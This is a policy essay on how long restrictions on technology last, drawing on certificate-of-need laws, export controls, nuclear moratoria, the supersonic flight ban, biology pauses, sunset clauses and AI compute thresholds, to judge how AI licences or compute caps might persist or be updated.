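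Tennessee also delayed its repeal. *Senate Bill 1369* (2026) originally exempted acute-care hospitals from the certificate-of-need requirement starting in July 2028, but amendments moved the date to July 2030. That is the last year of the federal programme, so a later legislature could cancel the repeal before it takes effect and lose little federal money. HFMA reports that a new hospital licence will replace the certificate and require hospitals to treat a comparable share of poor patients. If that works, it will protect charity care without letting officials decide how many hospitals an area needs.

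Other states have acted without a federal reward. Montana repealed most of its law in 2021, and South Carolina did the same in 2023. Several states have instead raised the spending level at which a project needs approval. Maine raised its threshold for facilities from $3 million to $7.5 million in 2026 and tied it to inflation. Rhode Island raised its threshold to $50 million and also removed the right of existing health facilities to object to a competitor's application. An AI licensing law would also have to settle whether developers can comment on rivals' applications, since they could use safety objections to delay them.

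### Licences for AI developers

Proposals for an AI licence are still little more than outlines. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license models above some level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models.

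Such a licence might have only a handful of holders. Virginia's four naturopaths may be weak evidence that this would make it easy to repeal, because their licence was probably worth very little. If 10,000 barbers each gained $1,000 a year from a licence, they would need an association to defend it. If five AI developers each gained $100 million a year from theirs, any one of them could pay for a campaign alone. The developers would have fewer votes than the barbers, who live in every legislator's district, but a licence with a few rich holders is probably more likely to persist, as long as it protects them.

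A licensing requirement may not protect large AI developers for long. A barber qualifies once, but an AI developer would probably need approval for each new model, much as a hospital needs a certificate for each expansion. A large developer might then want repeal because the requirement delays its own growth, which is why the hospital chain HCA wants certificate-of-need laws repealed. This motive could help explain why states have dropped those laws several times as often as occupational licences, although another explanation is that Congress had pushed some states into passing certificate-of-need laws they never wanted.

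State laws have been easier to challenge because reformers could point to states that managed without certificates, and the federal government could pay the rest to change. No higher government could pay Congress to repeal a federal AI licence, and the nearest comparison would be a foreign country with different companies and risks. These differences make a federal licence more likely to persist. But a single repeal would end it nationwide, whereas opponents of certificates have had to campaign state by state for 40 years. Idaho's cemeterian licence survived through neglect, but a federal AI licence would attract too much attention for that.

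The safety reason would probably do the most to keep an AI licence in place. Researchers could test whether certificate-of-need laws lowered hospital spending, and most states kept the laws anyway. It would be much harder to test whether an AI licence was preventing a rare catastrophe, and a legislator who voted to end it would risk far worse blame. Repeal might not last either. Colorado went without a funeral licence for about 40 years, on its reviewers' advice, and restored it within months of a scandal. An AI accident could bring back a licence just as quickly, even if the licence would not have prevented the accident.

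In one respect, a licence justified by safety may be less likely to persist. Hospitals can always argue that certificates help pay for charity care, because there will always be patients who can't pay. An AI licence would have no such permanent beneficiary unless the legislature created one, for instance by using licence fees to fund safety research or the regulator's other work. If general taxation funded these instead, there would be one less reason to keep the licence after the danger had passed.

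## Technology bans and computing limits: which ended and which stayed

A compute cap would control what AI models anyone may build, rather than who may build them, as a licence would. American governments have put bans or technical limits on fast computers, encryption, nuclear power, supersonic flight and risky biology since the 1970s. These cases are only analogies for AI, though the limits on computers are a fairly close one.

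### Export limits on fast computers

American officials required licences to export fast computers because they worried that foreign militaries would use them to simulate nuclear explosions or improve their missiles. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report by Congress's research service (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the speed limit for these exports was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of speed like FLOP/s.

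In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The Commerce Department raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, and in 1996 it dropped the licence requirement for exports to close allies. For China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the other "tier 3" countries, it required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers.

By March 2002 the tier 3 threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, having doubled about every 15 months from the 1996 civilian limit. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that a fixed threshold would soon have covered office equipment. A typical new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip, and a popular 32-processor server ran at 190,000 MTOPS.

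Presidents could raise the computing thresholds themselves because they were set in agency rules. Those rules continued under an executive order after the export statute expired in 1994, according to Johnson (2000) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Congress slowed increases to the computing limit. By 1997 a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute had obtained American computers without the required licences. That November Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but had to justify the change to Congress and then wait six months. Congress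 cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales to civilian buyers in the first 13 months, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that most of them did not require a licence. The act also required officials to check on computers after delivery. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks, some on machines that were by then too slow to need a licence.

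In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard for them remained, but that the act obliged him to keep them. He recommended that his successor seek a repeal. He also raised the notification level to match the licensing threshold, which left no exports to notify. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* gives 20 March 2001 as the date the notification duty stopped applying. Two years later, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions, so they stayed in force even though Clinton had made their main requirement irrelevant.

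It is less clear that the safety reason for limiting computer exports had lapsed when the limits were relaxed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the 1996 relaxation for relying on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that exports of fast computers could no longer be controlled. GAO found that tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The president's 1999 report justifying another increase in the limits discussed the economic importance of the computer industry but, according to GAO, did not assess how foreign military use would affect national security.

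The thresholds were also a poor test of danger. A foreign military could link many permitted computers into a cluster about as powerful as a forbidden one. By 2001 GAO, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and the think tank CSIS had recommended abandoning MTOPS. GAO later reported, however, that the Commerce and Defense Departments had studied only a few replacements.

The measure finally changed in 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new one. The new measure counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second (teraflops) and gives an ordinary processor a third of the weight of a specialised "vector" processor. The threshold started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and has since risen to 70. It still exists alongside the newer controls on AI chips.

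A compute threshold that officials can adjust might have a similar history. It could stop covering ordinary models within a few years even if nobody had shown that they were safe. The statute would remain, so a later government could use it to lower the threshold again.

### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted exports of encryption software because foreign governments and terrorists could use it to hide messages from American intelligence agencies. Until 1996, the State Department classified most of it as a munition. Starting in 1992, a software company could get quick approval to export a product if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

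A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and a spy can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, a 40-bit key would have taken about three seconds. A limit that let American agencies read foreign messages therefore also let criminals read the messages of American companies' customers.

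The Clinton administration loosened export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved oversight of commercial products to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review.

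American intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign messages, so the original danger remained. But the export controls on encryption had become largely futile, since foreign companies sold strong encryption and anyone could download free versions. The controls also cost a rich and well-organised industry a lot of money. More than half of the House had sponsored a bill to relax them, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case.

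Every step was an executive order or an agency rule. Relaxing the export limits was also politically easier than relaxing a developer licence would be, because the limits hurt the largest American software firms and protected none of them. A compute cap might have more defenders in the industry if it stopped newcomers from catching up with the firms already at the limit.

Although the rules were relaxed, exporters must still classify their encryption products, and some must file annual reports. The control list still uses 56 bits as a dividing line, as it did in 1998, but products above it now rarely need an individual licence.

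### State bans on new nuclear plants

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent disposal site in 1987, but political opposition stalled it, according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*. The commission has therefore been unable to make the required finding in the 50 years since the ban began.

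The official reason for California's nuclear ban is economic. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so two utilities argued that federal law displaced the ban. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the state's explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might face unpredictable costs or have to close. If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety and left the states other powers, a state might likewise defend a limit on data centres as a way to save electricity. Opponents would then find it harder to remove the limit by showing that AI had become safe.

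The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium* (2024) counts 16 states that have restricted nuclear plants since the 1970s. Minnesota banned new reactors, other states required a vote of the legislature or the public, and many made new plants wait for a solution to the waste problem. In 2016, Wisconsin became the first state to fully repeal its restriction. Kentucky followed in 2017, Montana in 2021, West Virginia in 2022, and Illinois and New Jersey in 2026, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a list from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group.

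World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* reports that eight states still have statewide restrictions: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. The remaining two have narrowed theirs. Connecticut exempted the site of its operating plant in 2022, and New York's restriction now covers only part of Long Island.

Other counts differ a little. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium* (2026) finds 14 states and dates Illinois's repeal to 2025. That repeal is hard to date because it happened in stages. Governor Pritzker vetoed a full repeal in 2023 but later that year signed a law allowing reactors of up to 300 megawatts. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports that the rest of the ban ended at the start of 2026.

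Six of the 16 states fully repealed their restrictions in ten years, a rate of about 4.6% a year, compared with zero in the decades before 2016. A steady yearly chance of repeal describes these laws poorly, because they hardly changed for a generation and then states began repealing them in quick succession. More repeals may follow, since seven of the 12 states that still had restrictions in December 2025 had pursued changes that year, according to *State Activities in Nuclear Overview* (2025) from GAIN, a federal programme that supports the nuclear industry.

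The states that repealed their laws mostly cited demand for electricity, climate goals and jobs. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, called the state's waste condition "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Being outdated and being impossible to meet are separate complaints. If the condition was meant to stop construction until somebody solved the waste problem, the fact that nobody could meet it meant only that the problem was unsolved. The new law instead accepts storage that complies with federal rules.

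Plants cool their spent fuel in pools for five to ten years and then seal it in steel or concrete casks. Sherrill's office said that this kind of storage had a perfect safety record in the United States. Supporters of repeal reasonably argue that it makes a permanent site less urgent.

However, the casks are temporary and sit at more than 70 sites, about a quarter of which no longer produce power. The government has paid utilities over $10 billion in damages for failing to collect the waste as promised. *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that a December 2025 study for Hawaii recommended keeping that state's moratorium. Whether the reason has lapsed depends on what it was. The fear that stored waste would soon harm people has weakened, but the objection to making waste with no permanent place for it is as strong as it was in 1976.

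The state laws probably prevented few reactors, because companies also stopped building them in the other 34 states. Between 1978 and 2013, no utility in the country started building a reactor that it later finished.

Critics of federal regulation blame the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules applied in every state. It kept adding requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and some forced utilities to alter half-built plants. Delays were expensive because interest rates were high. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 12% would owe about $3.5 billion after a five-year delay, not counting the cost of the alterations.

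Other evidence points to costs and demand. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year before 1973 but by less than 3% a year in the following decade, so utilities cancelled many reactors before the accident. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision made up most of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Georgia had never banned reactors, yet the two that a utility finished there in 2023 and 2024 cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

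Both explanations are probably partly right. They are hard to separate, because a regulator that orders a design change also creates more work for engineers and supervisors.

While no utility wanted to build a reactor, nobody had much reason to spend money on repealing a ban. The decades in which these laws stood untouched are therefore weak evidence of how long a ban would last if it stopped companies from doing something they wanted to do. A compute cap on AI would probably do that from its first day, so the repeals since 2016 may be the better guide.

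### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. An aircraft flying that fast creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud boom. The government had tested public reactions to these booms in the 1960s and received many complaints.

The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes ending the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, explains the agency's original reasoning, though it quotes little from the time. The FAA wanted to prevent sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. Researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was limited, so the agency used speed as a proxy, much as lawmakers now use training compute as a proxy for a model's danger. The agency acknowledged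 at the time that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

Aircraft can now fly supersonically without a sonic boom reaching the ground, under some conditions. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards. If an aircraft flies high enough and only moderately faster than sound, the shock waves can turn back before they reach the ground, an effect called Mach cutoff. NASA measured it in flight tests in 2012, and the manufacturer Boom Supersonic demonstrated it in February 2025. The reason for the ban no longer applies to flights like these, but it still applies to aircraft whose booms would disturb people below.

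The ban persisted even though the FAA could have changed it without Congress. The agency began considering new noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed some in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 to do more research. It proposed standards for take-off and landing in 2020, then turned to negotiating international ones. Few people had an urgent reason to press for more, because Concorde, the only supersonic airliner in regular service for most of that time, retired in 2003 and no manufacturer had a replacement ready to sell.

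The ban may have been one reason for that, because investors had little reason to fund an airliner that couldn't fly fast over the largest aviation market. The FAA could still authorise individual test flights, and it approved some for the manufacturer Hermeus in April 2026 (FAA, 2026). This exception let companies gather the evidence that the agency now cites against the ban.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on civil supersonic flight over land. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until July 2026. Under the proposal, operators could fly above Mach 1 if they first showed that the pressure from any boom at ground level would stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. NASA is testing an aircraft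 designed to make a quieter boom, but the proposal would not permit any boom above the new limit.

The 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land remains in force, since regulators were still considering changes in late October, according to AVweb's *NASA X-59 Begins Cross-Country Flight to Florida* (2026). The House passed a bill in March that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights that produce no boom at the surface. In June, Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reported that the Senate had yet to act and that the agency hoped to finish its rules by mid-2027. Public comments on the FAA's proposal closed on 17 August, and environmental and noise groups had already signalled opposition, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026).

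If the proposal succeeds, a direct test of the harm will replace the proxy, and the operator will have to show that it passes. An equivalent rule for AI would be much harder to write, because nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would help a terrorist or evade its developer's control the way a microphone measures a sonic boom.

### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. Scientists appear to have complied, though no law required it.

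The pause ended in February 1975, after about seven months, when scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, although they hadn't shown that these were safe. They set stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk and kept postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. It started to relax them in 1978, as researchers gained experience without serious accidents.

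Congress considered several bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. The NIH could therefore loosen its guidelines as it learned more. A statute might have given an agency the same power, or it might have written the 1977 precautions into law.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council relied on the universities to comply in good faith, and later extended the moratorium. A panel of residents then recommended letting the work go ahead under supervision. In February 1977, seven months after the moratorium began, the council replaced it with an ordinance that followed the panel's recommendation. Nearly 50 years later, the city still requires permits for the research.

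Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In January 2012, after two laboratories had altered bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year because governments wanted time to settle the rules, even though the researchers had strong professional reasons to resume and no law stopped them.

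The US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It also asked researchers with other funding to stop, but didn't force them to. It lifted the halt 38 months later, in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such projects. The danger of an accident remained, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding.

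### Whether legal form explains the difference

These histories suggest that pauses end quickly if they are voluntary or depend on funding, and last for decades if a legislature writes them into a statute. The pauses in biology lasted between seven months and a little over three years. None of the 16 states fully repealed its nuclear restriction before 2016, and an attempt to repeal the 1997 computer statute failed even though a president had called for its repeal.

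Although the supersonic ban is only an agency rule, it has outlasted all but a few of the nuclear statutes. An agency that can change a rule on its own may still leave it alone for half a century if nobody presses for a change. The encryption limits were also agency rules, but a powerful industry wanted them gone, and the strictest ended within a decade.

Restrictions that depend on funding can also last. The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which Congress has attached to its annual health spending bills since 1996, bars federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Funding restrictions would have looked durable if this section had used embryo research as its example instead of gain-of-function research.

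Even if legal form and duration matched perfectly, that wouldn't prove that the form determined how long a restriction lasted. Scientists are more likely to volunteer for a pause they expect to be short. A legislature is more likely to pass a statute when a dispute is bitter and the public wants a lasting answer. Some nuclear restrictions might have lasted just as long if they had been agency rules, because the same voters would have opposed removing them.

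The biological pauses also had replacements ready. People who still feared the experiments could accept guidelines or a special review instead, so ending a pause didn't remove all protection. Kentucky and New Jersey similarly replaced their requirement for permanent disposal of nuclear waste with one for approved storage. A temporary halt to AI training would probably be easier to end if developers and regulators had already agreed on the precautions that would replace it.

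Historical analogies can also mislead because writers tend to choose cases they have heard of. Suppose governments adopt 100 technology bans, of which 80 end within five years and 20 last 50 years. Historians write about 15 of the long bans but only 5 of the short ones. A reader of all the published cases would conclude that 75% of bans last 50 years, when only 20% do.

Choosing precedents by their outcomes can bias the comparison. An advocate of an AI pause might choose Asilomar because it ended well, while an opponent might choose nuclear power because it didn't. Looking only at prominent bans also leaves out proposals that failed and were soon forgotten.

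The count of state nuclear laws avoids part of this problem because it includes every state known to have passed one, whether or not the law survived. But nuclear power is still a famous case. A better study would list every technology restriction that governments adopted in a given period and track each one, as researchers did with occupational licences. Until someone does this, the cases below can show how a restriction ends or survives, but not how likely either outcome is for AI.

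| Restriction | Legal form | Stated reason | Has the reason weakened? | What loosened or ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of fast computers | Agency thresholds, with a 1997 statute on notice and waiting periods | Foreign weapons programmes | Partly, as fast machines became common | Presidents raised the thresholds; the measure changed in 2006 | Thresholds still exist 34 years after the 1992 limit |
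| Exports of strong encryption | Executive orders and agency rules | Access to foreign messages | The limits became largely futile, though the interest in reading messages remained | Foreign products, industry pressure and a court challenge | About 8 years from the 40-bit limit to the 2000 relaxation; lighter duties remain |
| State limits on nuclear plants | Statutes | Waste, cost and fear of accidents | Disputed | Demand for electricity, climate goals and jobs | 8 of 16 still statewide; California's is 50 years old |
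| Supersonic flight over land | Agency rule | Sonic booms | Yes, for flights whose booms don't reach the ground | A 2025 presidential order led to a proposed repeal | 53 years so far |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Voluntary | Unknown hazards of new organisms | Little by 1975, much more later | Graded precautions replaced it | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Funding condition | A laboratory accident that starts an epidemic | No | A special review replaced it | 38 months, with a new halt in 2025 |

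## Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and adjustable thresholds

The people who drafted the computer export limits and California's nuclear ban largely decided, at the outset, how hard each would be to loosen.

Legislators have three main devices for keeping a law from outlasting its reason, which differ in what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scheduled review requires officials to study the law and report on it, but the law continues unless the legislature acts on the report. Delegated adjustment lets an agency change part of the law, such as a compute threshold, without a new statute. If the agency does nothing, the threshold stays the same.

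### How an expiry date changes the vote

In the earlier model of a law whose strictness runs from 0 to 10, most legislators wanted 5, but one who wanted 7 could block any loosening. With a sunset clause, the law expires and strictness falls to 0 unless legislators agree to renew it. Supporters therefore need the vote of a legislator who wants a looser law. If she wants 2, they can renew the law at 4, which she will accept because 4 is no further from 2 than 0 is. If she wants 0, she will block every renewal, and the law will expire even though most legislators want 5.

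An expiry date therefore makes both useful and obsolete laws easier to end. The size of the effect depends on how likely the legislature is to renew them. If a law comes up for renewal every five years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the law has a 53% chance of surviving six votes over 30 years. If each renewal has a 98% chance, that rises to 89%, not far below the 94% implied by Freitas-Groff's average for laws in general.

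The law professor Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He argued that legislatures should normally prefer temporary laws when responding to a newly recognised risk. They know least about the risk when they first act, and they may overreact if a disaster has just happened. A temporary law lets them act and then decide again once they know more.

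A believable expiry date also helps with the problem Coate and Morris identified, in which legislators reject a law that would be useful for one year because they expect it to last for two. If they trusted the law to end on time, they could pass it. Firms would also have less reason to reorganise their businesses around it, so fewer of them would need it to continue.

Gersen's argument depends on the legislature learning something before the law expires. A duty to report accidents produces evidence every year, but a compute cap that stops researchers from training the models in question might leave legislators almost as uncertain at the first renewal as they were at the start.

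Rebecca Kysar, also a law professor, argued against temporary laws in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and *Lasting Legislation* (2011), using evidence mainly from tax. Each expiry date gives lobbyists a reason to return and politicians an opportunity to ask them for money. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to plan research without knowing whether the credit would still exist.

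More frequent lobbying doesn't necessarily mean more lobbying in total. At the 10% rate used earlier, a compute cap that brings firms $100 million a year is worth $1 billion to them if it is permanent, but about $379 million if it lasts five years. If firms could count on every renewal, a series of five-year caps would also be worth $1 billion, so they would have the same total at stake, spread across the renewals. Kysar's objection is stronger if each campaign has large fixed costs, or if politicians schedule expiry dates mainly to collect contributions.

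### What happened when laws reached their expiry dates

Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976, at the urging of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for open government. Supporters expected regular expiry dates to close unnecessary agencies. The first reviews ended a few minor boards and saved little money. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990 and found that sunset reviews had done more to improve oversight than to abolish agencies. Legislatures usually renewed the agencies they reviewed, as they did with occupational licences.

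Texas has used its sunset law more aggressively. Since 1977 the legislature has abolished roughly 90 agencies under it, although other agencies took over the work of more than half of them. Politicians can also exploit a sunset deadline. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor held up a routine bill extending the state medical board and four other agencies because he wanted a special session on unrelated legislation. He got the session, and the legislature then extended the agencies.

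In 1994 Congress passed the assault weapons ban, which prohibited making or selling certain semi-automatic guns, or magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted those people already owned. Its supporters accepted a ten-year expiry date to get it through, and the House passed it by 216 votes to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote on renewal, and the ban expired that September.

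The ban could expire without anyone showing that the danger had passed. A 2004 study led by the criminologist Christopher Koper found that the ban's effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best, partly because so many exempt magazines remained in circulation. Both sides could cite this finding, opponents as a reason to let the ban expire and supporters as a reason to make it stricter or longer. The House passed a new ban in 2022, but the Senate did not take it up. Reviving the ban was hard because a new bill had to pass the same veto points that protect existing laws from repeal.

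**Surveillance powers.** Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each time, intelligence officials warned that a lapse would endanger the country, and few legislators wanted to be blamed if an attack followed a lapse.

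The renewals did change the law. By 2024, court opinions had revealed that the FBI had repeatedly and improperly searched the collected data for information about Americans. A House amendment to require warrants for such searches failed in a 212–212 tie. Its supporters probably would not have got that vote without the expiry date. The 2024 renewal placed new limits on FBI searches but also widened the range of businesses that had to help with surveillance.

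Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, several times after 2001. It lapsed in March 2020 when the House, the Senate and the president failed to agree on terms, but investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994, came back briefly in 2000 and lapsed again in August 2001. Exporters still needed licences, because presidents declared a national emergency and continued the controls under a separate emergency-powers statute. The lapse did lower maximum penalties for some of that time. In 2018 Congress passed a replacement with no expiry date, which now supports the controls on AI chips. By then the controls had operated for about 23 years without the statute that created them. The statute behind a compute cap could likewise expire on schedule while the cap continued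 under some other power, unless the drafters had ruled that out.

The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act is a more encouraging case. Parliament passed it in March 2020 with a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Ministers ended some powers early, and most of the remaining temporary ones expired in March 2022. But most lockdown rules relied on a 1984 public-health statute that has no such limit. Voters could also see that the emergency was easing, which they may not be able to do with AI.

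An AI restriction could resemble either the gun ban or section 702. If only safety groups defended it and the companies it restricted were its only well-organised critics, those companies might only need to stall its renewal for it to lapse. If intelligence agencies or large developers wanted the restriction, renewal could become routine.

### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

A fixed compute threshold will stop covering the models its drafters had in mind years before any expiry date arrives. If better algorithms make training *k* times as efficient each year, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *k* years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 after about 2.1 years at *k* = 3, or about 1.3 years at *k* = 6. The nine-month doubling time cited earlier corresponds to a *k* of about 2.5, at which the tenfold fall takes about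 two and a half years.

Capabilities can therefore keep rising under a compute cap. If training efficiency triples each year (*k* = 3), a developer that trains at a cap of 10^26 FLOP can, after 2.1 years, build a model that would have needed 10^27 FLOP at the start. Improvements made after training add to this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites evidence that they can be equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much training compute, or another one and a half to three years of progress at the same rate.

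Meanwhile, developers spend more on training, so more models cross the threshold. A regulator must lower the threshold to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to cover only the largest models. The table assumes threefold efficiency gains and, for illustration, that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year.

| Years after adoption | Threshold that tracks a fixed capability | Threshold that tracks the largest models |
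|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,700. An instruction to keep the threshold up to date is of little use unless it specifies which of the two the regulator should follow.

Some researchers have proposed measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for algorithmic progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 terms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that the adjustment would ignore new protective measures. A threshold adjusted this way would keep restricting the same capability even after new safeguards had made it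 safe.

### Updating and expiry in four AI texts

The main laws and bills combine these devices in different ways.

| | Who changes the compute threshold | Can it loosen as well as tighten? | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes, to reflect the state of the art | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | Yes, but a fixed cost floor limits tightening | None |
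| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | Yes, but only by a new statute | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress and the president, on a proposal from the energy secretary | Yes, but only with their approval | The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art". The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty to update. But the Commission judges when an update is necessary, and the act still had the original number in July 2026. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which would justify a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which could justify a higher one as bigger training runs become ordinary.

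The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold's aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models. The Commission could therefore raise the threshold to exclude older models. Excluding the newest ones would be harder, because some models are always the most advanced, whether or not they are dangerous. Even if researchers solved the problem of controlling AI, a threshold that followed the frontier would still cover the next models. Setting the threshold high enough to exclude every model would probably exceed the power the legislature gave the Commission.

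The procedure is much easier than passing a statute. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament can object only if a majority of all its members, not just those voting, support the objection.

The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke it at any time. This is nearly the reverse of a sunset clause, because if Parliament ended the power, developers' duties would continue and the threshold would stay the same until a new statute changed it. Opponents of the restriction might then lose their easiest way to loosen it.

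A company can argue from the start that its large model is harmless, and some companies can also ask for a later review. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose smaller model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. It can ask again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to the provider of a model that is covered because of its compute. A large 2024 model that has since proved harmless would therefore stay covered unless the threshold rose or the Commission agreed to release it.

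The act also schedules reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as hiring, once a year. From August 2028 it must also report every four years on whether to extend the categories of high-risk use or add new ones, but that instruction does not mention removing any. From August 2029 it must report on the whole act every four years and attach a proposal for amendment "where appropriate", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such a proposal could loosen the act, but it would have to pass as ordinary legislation.

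**SB 1047.** The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's two compute thresholds, one for new models and one for fine-tuned ones, by January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member board, whose members could have no financial interest in the companies it regulated, would have had to approve the changes. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. Arnold and Bernardo mistakenly wrote that the final draft's only updating mechanism was an adjustment for inflation.

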